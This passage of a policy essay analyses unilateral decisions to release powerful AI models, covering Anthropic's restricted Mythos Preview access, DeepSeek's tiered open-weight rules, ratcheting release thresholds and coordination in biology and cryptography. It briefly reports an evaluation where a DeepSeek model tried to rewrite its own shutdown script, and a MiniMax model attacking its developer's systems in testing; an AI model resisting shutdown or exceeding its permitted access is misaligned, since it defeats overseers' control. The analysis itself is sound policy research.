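The restricted release gave access to fifty chosen organisations and excluded almost everyone else. A week after the launch, OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to a programme based on identity checks and published criteria. But OpenAI was promoting a competing product, and it too kept its most permissive model for a smaller, more carefully vetted group. Google published no selection criteria for its later programme, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*.

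The best argument for giving large companies access first is that other people run their software. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, its customers benefit without needing access to the model. The benefit is smaller for a hospital with unusual equipment, or for an organisation already under attack, as Hugging Face found when American models refused to help it analyse malicious code.

In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. In October, it combined Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts still saw fixing flaws as the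 main difficulty.

Anthropic was never the only party to the decision. In late April the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had urged the company not to widen access, on national security grounds. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run projects like this. Such a body could make the choice more legitimate, but it would still have to turn away some defenders as long as it could not reliably tell them from attackers.

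### What the delay was worth

Nobody leaked Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's restriction lasted as long as the company wanted, but it covered only Anthropic's own model. OpenAI decided when the public could use a close rival under supervision, and Moonshot decided when anyone could download a comparable model. Anthropic's caution delayed supervised public access to similar capabilities by about three weeks and downloads by about seven months.

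The curse explains why the lead could not last, but OpenAI was not a reckless optimist overriding everyone else, since both it and Anthropic kept their least restricted models for vetted users. The two companies disagreed about when safeguards were good enough for other users. Moonshot fits that description better because it gave up control of its model altogether.

It is harder to say whether waiting was right. No known disaster followed the public release of GPT-5.5 or Fable 5, but both had safeguards, so their releases are weak evidence of what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released without any in April. The more realistic alternative was to release it with the safeguards Anthropic had then. If such safeguards were sufficient, as OpenAI believed, ordinary customers waited nine weeks for little benefit. If Anthropic was right that they weren't, the delay kept criminals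 from using a model that was much better at writing exploits while Mozilla and others fixed vulnerabilities.

In the basic model of the curse, each action has a fixed value, V*. Here, the value of a later release depended on what defenders did first, because an exploit is useless against a flaw that everyone has patched. The delay made later releases safer for Firefox, but for many open-source projects it produced a list of problems that nobody had time to fix.

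An actor who followed the principle of conformity would have known to hesitate in April, but the principle would not have helped it decide what to do while waiting. Anthropic set aside up to 25 times as much money for running the model as it donated to open-source security groups, but within seven weeks it reported a shortage of people to check and fix what the model found.

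## Release rules that depend on what others have released

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of the rules it will use to decide whether the public can download its models. Under these rules, it will compare each new model with what other developers already offer. This comparison can keep a developer from withholding something that everyone can get elsewhere, but it also gives the most permissive developer influence over what the others publish.

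### DeepSeek's three levels

*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the 12-page summary. DeepSeek will test each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area it will compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, and then assign one of three levels.

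| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but short of the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, a written internal record of it, and the committee's approval |

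A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek would not accept. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), DeepSeek bases its red lines on a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The analysis covers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what it would help them do.

DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area and ignores overall rankings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This matters because a model can be mediocre in general but excellent at hacking. Reaching L3 in one area is enough to trigger the strictest rule.

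The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. If the company finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

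At every level, DeepSeek will test a model without its hosted safeguards before publishing the weights. These safeguards are filters that run on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download the model don't get them. Concordia AI had published an evaluation, commissioned by DeepSeek, on 25 November. In it, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the filters on and 40% with them off, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. A model that passes as a hosted service may therefore fail as a download, and DeepSeek requires separate approval for each.

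At L2 the company also prefers safeguards that keep working after release. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one example, although users can often undo it. Removing dangerous material before training may last longer, but it can take away abilities defenders need.

The policy's status is uncertain. On 4 December 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and relied on copies that readers had saved. The removal alone doesn't show that DeepSeek has abandoned the rules, because the company may have taken the document down to correct it.

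### Where recent models would have fallen

Most of the open releases that worried security experts in 2026 would probably have been classed as L2 for hacking. GLM-5.2 and then Kimi K3 became the best open model at hacking without reaching the closed frontier. K3.1 Pro came closer, but closed developers had moved further ahead by the time Moonshot published the model's weights.

As long as open models trail closed ones by several months, few of them will reach L3, so the policy's most discussed part, the near-ban on publishing frontier models, would seldom apply. Most of DeepSeek's choices will be at L2, where the committee has more discretion.

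The border between the two levels also moves. Suppose the best closed model scores 130 on a hacking test and DeepSeek has a model that scores 135, which makes it L3. If a closed competitor reaches 150 six months later, the same DeepSeek model becomes L2. It is as capable as before, though defenders may have used the time to fix the flaws it could exploit. As Project Glasswing showed, some defenders do this much faster than others. Time should therefore count in a model's favour only if somebody has checked what defenders did during it.

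### Marginal risk and the conduct of rivals

The US government used this kind of comparison before DeepSeek did. In a July 2024 report on open models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, used marginal risk as its standard, meaning the risk that open weights add to the risks of closed models and other existing technology. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time and recommended that the government keep monitoring them. OpenAI applied similar reasoning in 2025 when it compared gpt-oss with other developers' open models.

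Under the US standard, a developer could argue that an open model adds little risk if a closed model already has the same dangerous ability, but DeepSeek's policy makes publication harder when a model matches the closed ones. DeepSeek's approach is more sensible because a closed model that refuses a criminal's requests isn't a full substitute for an open one.

American developers have also made some of their safety commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

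Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception. If another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because the additional risk from its models would be small. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google said more generally, in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. All three companies revise these documents, so the wording from 2024 and 2025 may no longer be in force.

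These clauses mostly concern safeguards, whereas DeepSeek's levels concern the release of weights, but both have the same weakness. One reckless developer could give every other company grounds to lower its standards considerably, even if each company kept its promise to stay more careful than that developer.

### When withholding a model achieves little

The reasoning behind all these rules is sound for a single decision. Suppose an open model lets attackers do 100 units of damage a year, and publishing a second, equally capable model would raise the total to 101. The second developer would add only one unit of damage by publishing, so withholding the model would be a mistake if it would do more than one unit of good a year.

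An L1 model may offer the usual benefits of open weights while giving attackers almost nothing new. If DeepSeek withheld such a model, many users would download a competitor's instead.

A weaker model can add more risk than its test scores suggest. The strongest open model may need several expensive servers, while a slightly weaker one may run on a home computer. The weaker model would count as L1 even though it would put similar abilities within reach of many more people. A fair comparison has to include the cost of running each model and the work needed to misuse it.

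The first release also has a much larger effect than the single-decision reasoning suggests. In the example, the first developer added 100 units of damage and gave every later developer a reason to publish. The later developers may each be right that their own release matters little, but their reasoning depends on an earlier decision that may have been wrong. The most permissive actor therefore both releases its own model and changes which releases the others consider acceptable.

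### How small steps add up

Now suppose that every developer may publish a model up to 10% more capable than the best open one. The first raises the best score from 100 to 110. The second measures its 10% from 110, so it can reach 121, and the process continues. After n releases the score is

100 × 1.1^n

The table compares this rule with two others. One permits only models weaker than the best open model, and the other permits increases of 10% up to a fixed limit of 140.

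| Releases | Up to 10% above the best open model | Only weaker models | Up to 10% above, with a limit of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 100 | 121 |
| 3 | 133 | 100 | 133 |
| 4 | 146 | 100 | 140 |
| 5 | 161 | 100 | 140 |

Under the first rule, five releases raise the best score by 61%, and eight would more than double it, even though each developer can truthfully report that it added only 10%. The baseline can only go up, because nobody can recall the published weights.

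Real steps can be larger than 10%. Kimi K3 scored a third higher on the test of Chrome flaws than GLM-5.2, which had come out less than two months earlier. Through the ratchet, a rule can allow a large total increase without anybody deciding in favour of one. That increase isn't necessarily bad, because test scores don't directly measure harm and some increases may help defenders more than attackers.

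The basic model of the curse gives a reason to be especially careful with small steps. If five developers judge independently, the probability that at least one takes a harmful step of V* = −1 is 57.8%, so the expected harm is 0.58. If that step is split into five, each with V* = −0.2, and the developers' estimates are as noisy as before, the probability that at least one developer favours any given small step is 93.5%. The expected total harm rises to 0.93.

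This result depends on how well developers judge small differences. If their errors shrink in proportion to the size of the step, dividing a step into smaller ones doesn't change the expected harm. Errors probably do shrink, because two similar models are easier to compare than two very different ones, but less than proportionally, because much of the uncertainty about how people will use the models remains.

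### Does DeepSeek's policy ratchet?

L1 by itself cannot raise the maximum ability of open models. A developer following it publishes only models weaker than the best open one, so the best one stays the same no matter how many weaker models appear. If every developer followed L1, the maximum would stop rising.

But DeepSeek's L1 still depends on what other companies release. If a competitor publishes a much stronger model, that raises the limit for L1, and a DeepSeek model that was L2 the day before can become L1 and no longer need the committee's approval.

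L2 allows DeepSeek to raise the limit itself. The main protection against a ratchet at L2 is the red-line analysis, which works like the fixed limit in the table if the red lines don't move. They may move, since DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. A committee that has approved one model may find it natural to approve another that is only slightly more dangerous. 程 also asks how anyone will measure the safety margin required at L3.

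DeepSeek has anticipated part of the problem. For each kind of harm, it will record both how much a release adds and how much it contributes to the accumulated risk. In the example, the fifth developer would have to report an increase of 61% as well as its own 10%. This works only if the company keeps measuring from the same starting point, because the total will always look small if it resets that point with every new generation of models.

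### Developers who grade themselves

Even a rule that permits only models weaker than the best open one can ratchet upward if developers misjudge their own models. Suppose a new model is truly 5% better at hacking than the best open one, and test errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5%. One developer has a 15.9% chance of wrongly classifying such a model as weaker. If five developers each have such a model and test it independently, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one makes this mistake. These figures match those for the harmful step in the basic model because the most favourable error again determines the outcome.

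If the rule included a buffer, requiring a model to score at least 10% below the best open one, the five developers would wrongly release a model of this kind only 0.7% of the time. However, they would also withhold some models that really are weaker. DeepSeek has no published buffer of this sort between L1 and L2. A shared outside test would also reduce the problem, because there would be only one possible error instead of five, but an error in that test would mislead all the developers at once.

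A company can make honest errors, but it also has a reason to look for the most favorable test when its rivals are publishing stronger models. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

DeepSeek has promised to keep the people who test its models independent of those who manage releases. This should help, but both groups work for the same company, and the rules allow outside experts on the committee without requiring any. DeepSeek will also publish a statement with each model that summarises the tests and explains the decision. It has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin, so outsiders may be unable to check the company's finding that there is one.

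### Is a norm forming among Chinese developers?

Other Chinese companies have recently announced limits too. Guancha (观察者网) reports that Alibaba and Tencent plan to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks because of the risks of publishing weights. Moonshot and Z.ai had already taken their own precautions with K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3.

MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, has gone further with M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. During testing, M4 broke published encryption methods that had no known attacks and combined software flaws to attack the company's own systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a limited number of approved research institutions in China. Anthropic similarly offered Mythos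 Preview to selected organisations, but MiniMax's restriction protects defenders in only one country when attackers could be anywhere.

Ma quotes Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who describes the new measures as "stricter release thresholds for frontier systems" rather than a retreat from openness. The timing supports that view, since several competitors have restricted dangerous abilities within a few months, although they have used different methods and none has given up open weights.

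It is weaker evidence that they feel bound by a common rule. The companies may be responding separately to the same security problems or to what they expect from the government. Restricting the public version of a model can also help sell a more capable one. Some of the measures may do little. Moonshot's cut in hacking data barely weakened K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba and Tencent still have to show that their measures work. A norm would be easier to recognise if a company withheld a model that it could profitably have published, or if companies criticised a developer that released too much.

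A norm could reduce the danger even if only some developers follow it. In the basic model, if four of five developers refuse to take a harmful step and the fifth relies on its own judgment, the chance that someone takes it falls from 57.8% to 15.9%. But if the four have agreed only to stay below the best open model, then once the fifth mistakenly releases a more capable one, their rules allow them to publish almost anything up to that new level.

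## Researchers who coordinated before publishing

When each company applies its own release rules, one permissive company can still undo the caution of the rest. In three recent cases, researchers consulted others involved before publishing. Biologists agreed to warn against an organism that some of them had hoped to build. A team led by Microsoft helped DNA suppliers repair their screening software before describing its weakness. Anthropic showed the designers of a signature scheme how to attack it, weeks before the public found out. All three efforts went well, but the researchers had advantages that AI developers mostly lack when deciding whether to release a model.

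### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, and life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. It is still hypothetical, but chemists already study mirror-image molecules. Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that these molecules could help chemists find better medicines. According to ORF Middle East, the fear is that a mirror bacterium could evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants, and spread through the environment because natural predators could not control it.

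Thirty-eight scientists published a warning in *Science* in December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), with a 299-page technical report. They included synthetic biologists, immunologists and ecologists, among them two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Two of the 38 later wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology. They thought somebody could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years.

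According to the press release, *Policy Forum* (2024), the scientists had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could be so dangerous. Someone who knows how to build a cell may not know how an immune system would respond to it, so the people closest to building mirror bacteria could easily have underestimated the risk. Bringing in other specialists corrected for this, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

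A private agreement among the 38 would have bound only them, and any other laboratory could have continued in good faith, unaware of the danger. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay about the warning, argues that people can avoid the threat "only if we have common knowledge of it". In the basic model of the curse, a warning that halved everyone's typical error would reduce the chance that at least one of five actors takes the harmful step (V* = −1) from 57.8% to 10.9%. With twenty actors, the chance would fall from 96.8% to 36.9%, so a warning alone may not be enough once many laboratories can take that step.

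Publishing also carried little risk, because the technology was at least a decade away. The warning could draw a malicious reader's attention to mirror bacteria, but nobody could make them yet. The horsepox paper, by contrast, described a method that had already worked.

The scientists asked others to check their findings and to study the risks further. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they were safe. This puts the burden of proof on the builders, as Lentzos wanted for dangerous biology in general, but it does less damage here than it could have done with botulinum toxin H. Researchers can study much of the risk without making a mirror organism, and the scientists believed that a ban on making one would barely affect useful work.

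The number of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks, since people who disagree with a warning don't sign it. But the signatories who had worked towards mirror organisms are more convincing than critics with no stake in the research, because they were arguing against their own earlier goals.

### Where biologists still disagree

John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland, who quotes him, writes that preventing it is proving harder than one might think and that scientists still have to decide where to draw the line.

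Scientists therefore disagree less about the finished organism than about the research leading up to it. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some want to ban this research or at least restrict it heavily. A ban on the organism alone would protect medical work on mirror molecules but let laboratories make most of the parts. Each part might look harmless beside what others had already made, which is the same ratchet that threatens release rules for AI models. A ban that also covered the earlier research would give up some medical benefits to prevent a danger that may never arise.

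Scientists planned further meetings to examine the findings, including at the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. In October 2025, *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) commented on a workshop about the biosafety and biosecurity of mirror life. The US funding ban of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. A reliable test would help people detect violations of a ban, but perhaps too late to contain the organism.

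### Repairing DNA screening before publication

Companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences with software that mostly compares orders with known threats. AI tools for designing proteins can now propose versions of a known protein that have different sequences, and the software may not recognise them.

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether biosecurity screening tools could catch AI-generated variants of hazardous proteins, and published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They generated more than 75,000 variants on a computer, and the tools missed thousands of them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

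According to Horvitz's page on *The Paraphrase Project*, the team worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test and repair the software before publishing. They updated the databases of threats and adjusted the programs. GlobalSpec reports that in a second trial the repaired tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

| | What the screening tools did |
|---|---|
| Before the repairs | Missed thousands of the more than 75,000 variants |
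| After the repairs | Caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences and missed 3% |

These figures show a real improvement but not its exact size, because the first covers all the variants and the second covers only the most dangerous ones. The team also noted that nobody knew how the predicted proteins would behave in reality. Some might do nothing, so the share that got through overstates the share that could have hurt anyone.

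The repairs help only at suppliers that install them, and deal mainly with altered versions of known threats. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was glad that researchers had recognised the problem early, but said it would be harder to predict dangerous proteins that nobody has designed yet.

Wittmann and colleagues published their main findings but put the sensitive data under managed access. Researchers who want the data must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit that checks who they are and why they need it. The bird flu board had no such system. Managed access lets other scientists check and extend the work without giving the data to everyone, though a recipient could still leak it, as happened with LLaMA's weights.

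### HAWK: weeks of warning before a next-day withdrawal

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST advanced it and eight other candidates to the third round of a competition for new schemes.

To forge a HAWK signature, an attacker had to work out a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The mathematicians Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an extra symmetry in HAWK's lattice would reduce this to a problem about half the size, but they had not found one that worked against HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in lattices.

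Straznickas and Weis estimate in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the attack cuts the work needed to break the smaller of the two proposed versions from 2^150 operations to 2^108, which is about four trillion times less but still far too much for any computer. They recovered keys only for a deliberately weak version that the designers had published for people to practise on. No users were in danger because HAWK, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), was only a proposal that nobody had deployed or adopted as a standard.

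Anthropic showed HAWK's designers the attack in June and arranged with them when to make it public. They withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published, having had roughly four to eight weeks to check the attack. Straznickas and Weis thank them for reviewing the work and for advice on crediting earlier research. Anthropic also gave advance copies to the US government and to companies. The designers wrote on the scheme's website, *Hawk*, that simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would have made it uncompetitive.

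| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic shows its attack to HAWK's designers |
| 25 June | Another team publishes a possible and much faster attack, which depends on unproven assumptions |
| 5 July | Markku-Juhani Saarinen, working with AI, reports that one of the assumptions fails |
| 17 July | Date on the draft of a separate, weaker attack found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes |
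| 29 July | The designers withdraw HAWK |

Other researchers were evidently close. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing, and that a person reached similar results later in the week of publication. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), writing for a security company, takes the GPT-5.6 attack as a sign that the ability was spreading beyond one laboratory. The company sells related services, but the dates support its point.

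When several people are close to a result, a finder can keep it private only briefly. Suppose that others discover a flaw at random times, on average once every m months. The chance that nobody else has found it after t months is

e^(−t/m)

If m is six months, there is an 85% chance that nobody else finds the flaw during a one-month wait, but only a 14% chance during a one-year wait. Coordination therefore works best when somebody can fix the flaw quickly.

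Others could also check the attack quickly, which helped. Green points out that Anthropic could send its code to anyone, who could then see whether it recovered keys. Another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of publication. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AI's second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. An outsider warned of such a result might have to take it on trust or spend weeks checking it.

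In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) says that he wants cryptographers to have powerful open models and that open science must resist control by companies and governments. Mythos Preview was not publicly available, so Anthropic decided which schemes its model examined and who heard the results first. Warning HAWK's designers early was generous, but it did not give other designers the same means to test their own work.

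Anthropic acknowledges that a flaw in a system people already use would raise harder questions, and wants universities, governments and companies to help answer them. HAWK was a proposal, so its designers could remove the problem by withdrawing it. If a similar flaw were found in a cipher that protects banks and hospitals, many organisations would have to replace the cipher, and warning them all would make it nearly impossible to keep the flaw secret.

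### Why coordination was easier here

The three cases share several conditions that make it easier to hold back.

| | Mirror life | DNA screening | HAWK | A powerful AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could act alone | Nobody yet | Other researchers with similar tools | A few teams of cryptographers | A few developers, then more within months |
| Who could remove the danger | Researchers, by not building it | Suppliers of DNA and screening software | The designers | Many separate organisations |
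| Pressure to publish at once | Weak | Weak | Some, for credit and publicity | Strong, from customers and competitors |
| When the wait could end | No wait needed | Once the repairs worked | Once the designers had checked the attack | Often unclear |

Coordination is easier with fewer capable actors, because each must independently decide to cooperate. If each has a 95% chance of cooperating, all members of a group of five will cooperate 77% of the time, but all members of a group of twenty will do so only 36% of the time. The number of actors mattered less for HAWK because an early announcement would have endangered nobody, even though several teams were looking for attacks and two made their work public within weeks of each other.

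Professional habits probably mattered more. Security researchers often practice responsible disclosure, which means telling the owner of a faulty system before they tell the public. Cryptographers also expect people to attack proposed schemes, so HAWK's designers could treat the attack as help. AI developers have begun to share models with government testers and selected defenders, but they have no common rule about when to release them. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when its safeguards were good enough.

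The biggest difference is that suppliers could fix each of these faults. Once they have repaired their software, a paper about the old weakness is much less useful to an attacker, so publishing can change from harmful to useful within months. Fixing one flaw doesn't make an AI model's abilities harmless, because the model can look for others. Even with the head start from Project Glasswing, open-source maintainers could not keep up.

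Commercial pressure makes such coordination harder. Anthropic gained publicity from the HAWK attack but lost little by waiting until the end of July. A developer that holds back a finished model gives up sales, and a rival may release one first. The developer will also find it harder to tell whether a competitor wants more time for safety or for its own product.

### Has anyone tried to defy the restraint?

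So far, no dissenter has had both the means and the will to override any of these arrangements. People have followed the warning about mirror life, but they can't yet do what it warns against. The other team working on HAWK published its claimed attack in June, but that was an ordinary contribution to a public competition. Managed access to the protein design data would be seriously tested if a researcher who had received the data came to believe that everyone should have it.

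Mirror life is likely to be the hardest test of such coordination. In ten or thirty years, a laboratory may be able to build a mirror bacterium and believe it can do so safely. If it has private money and works in a country without a ban, neither the 2024 signatures nor the American funding rules will stop it.

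## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the cases. "Known harm" means serious harm that somebody has publicly linked to the step, so an entry of "none" does not prove that the step was safe.

| Step | Capable actors | Did most hold back? | Who went first | Stated reason | Could anyone undo it? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the bird flu results, 2011–12 | At least two teams | No | Fouchier, at a conference | Better flu surveillance | No | None |
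| Withholding the botulinum toxin H sequence, 2013 | One team | Nobody else had the strain | The discoverers | No antitoxin seemed to work | Yes | Slower research |
| Making and publishing horsepox, 2016–18 | A few teams, many journals | Unclear | Evans's team and *PLOS One* | A vaccine, and proof that it was possible | No | None |
| Publishing a full-size copy of GPT-2, 2019 | More than five groups | Yes | Two Brown students | Copying was easy, and defenders needed it | No | None |
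| Sharing a GPT-3-class model, 2022 | A few rich organisations | Yes | Meta, then BigScience | Wider access for research | No | None |
| Leaking LLaMA, 2023 | Everyone with the weights | Yes | An anonymous 4chan user | None known | No | None |
| Publishing DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | A few developers | Yes | DeepSeek | Leads are brief, and openness attracts talent | No | None |
| Publishing GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 2026 | A few developers | Yes | Z.ai, then Moonshot | Unclear | No | Too early to say |
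| Opening a model close to Mythos to the public, 2026 | Two, then more | They split | OpenAI | Its safeguards were good enough | Yes, through hosting | None |
| Building a mirror bacterium | Nobody yet | Yes | Nobody | None | Probably not | Not built |
| Publishing the DNA screening flaw, 2025 | Unknown | Unclear | A Microsoft-led team, after repairs | Better screening | No, but suppliers could fix the flaw | None |
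| Publishing an attack on HAWK, 2026 | A few teams | No | Another team, then Anthropic | Testing a proposed standard | No, but the designers withdrew HAWK | None |

In five of the twelve cases, most of those able to act held back, but someone acted anyway. All five involve language model weights, which nobody can take back once they are released. The only clear harm in the table's last column came from withholding something.

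That column makes the people who acted look better than it should, because harm from a downloaded file is hard to trace. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found few concrete examples of DeepSeek's models causing serious harm, though there had been reports of cyberattacks. It cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a warning. People discovered after its release that the model could produce child sexual abuse material, and taking it down did not remove existing copies.

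The table also doesn't show why the most permissive actor went first. In the unilateralist's curse, that actor is assumed to have made an honest mistake, but the same pattern appears when the actor profits from the step, or fully understands the consequences but wants something different from everyone else.

### Honest misjudgment

If an actor is honestly mistaken, learning what others know should change what it does. This happened in several of the biology cases. Tests by other laboratories exposed the error about botulinum toxin H, and biologists who had hoped to build mirror organisms turned against the idea after working through the risks with other specialists. New data also changed the bird flu board's mind, though in favour of publication.

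Bostrom and colleagues describe an older example. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which triggered the British bomb project. Whether or not his disclosure was a mistake, he changed course when his view of the facts changed. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon.

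Connor Leahy's reversal over GPT-2 fits the pattern less well. Discussion changed his decision by giving him a new reason for restraint, the habit of respecting other researchers' safety concerns, rather than by correcting his estimate of the model's danger. It probably helped that he had no product to sell.

Information had less effect in the case of Kimi K3. Moonshot published the weights a day ahead of schedule, four days after the British and American testing institutes reported on the model's hacking skills, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The company may have read the findings and considered the risk acceptable, but the findings evidently did not delay the release. They may have had a later effect, since Moonshot did try to limit the hacking skills of its next model.

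### Private gain

A company may also publish because it pays to, even if it knows how much harm will follow. Commey describes a laboratory that chooses the release policy with the highest value of

U = π − χJ

Here π is the laboratory's profit, J is the total harm from the policy, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory takes into account, for example because it would have to pay compensation. Suppose publishing a model would earn the laboratory 10 units and do 100 units of harm. If χ is 5%, the laboratory counts only 5 units of harm against its 10 units of profit, so it publishes. If a new liability law raised χ to 20%, the laboratory would count 20 units and would not publish.

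Better information would not have stopped this laboratory, because it already knew the harm. It could stop a laboratory that sincerely believes its model is harmless. That laboratory expects no harm, so a law that makes it pay 20% of the harm has little effect unless the threat of a lawsuit makes it test the model more carefully.

Commey mentions that a company can profit from open release by attracting users to its other products, undercutting a competitor or setting a technical standard. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, with Meta, which can also use AI to advance its other businesses. Openness can also attract a lot of outside work. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. But it also notes that freely reusable resources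 can make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor later.

Meta's reversals are hard to explain by fear of misuse alone. It launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. By August, it had released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and said it would publish the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, as Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* reports. The best models became better at hacking in 2026, so one would expect a company mainly worried about misuse to become more cautious. Better safeguards might explain the return to openness, but so might competition from Chinese models.

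It is less clear that open releases take much revenue from competitors. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that people used both open and closed models more after R1 came out. It also finds that Kimi K3 offered no clear economic advantage over competing frontier models, once one accounts for its speed and the amount of text it generates. These findings suggest that if DeepSeek or Moonshot hoped to hurt American laboratories, they had limited success, but the findings don't rule out that motive.

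Private gain can favour secrecy too. As Commey points out, hosted access protects subscription revenue and gives the developer data about its users, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A laboratory that keeps all of this income but ignores the benefits to outside defenders may release too little. So in the five language model cases, the fact that most of the actors capable of release held back doesn't show that they thought release was dangerous.

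### Different values and the free driver

Bostrom and colleagues use geoengineering to illustrate error, but the economist Martin Weitzman modelled the same technology with nobody making a mistake. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) begins by contrasting two ways of limiting global warming. Cutting emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere might cost only about $8 billion a year, so a single medium-sized economy could do it alone. The danger is then too much spraying, and Weitzman calls the country that wants the most a "free driver".

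In the model, each country i has a preferred amount of geoengineering, x_i. A country that is losing land to the sea might want a lot, while others want little or none. They all have to live with the same actual amount, y, and a country's loss grows in proportion to its distance from what it wanted:

loss = λ(y − x_i) if there is too much

loss = (1 − λ)(x_i − y) if there is too little

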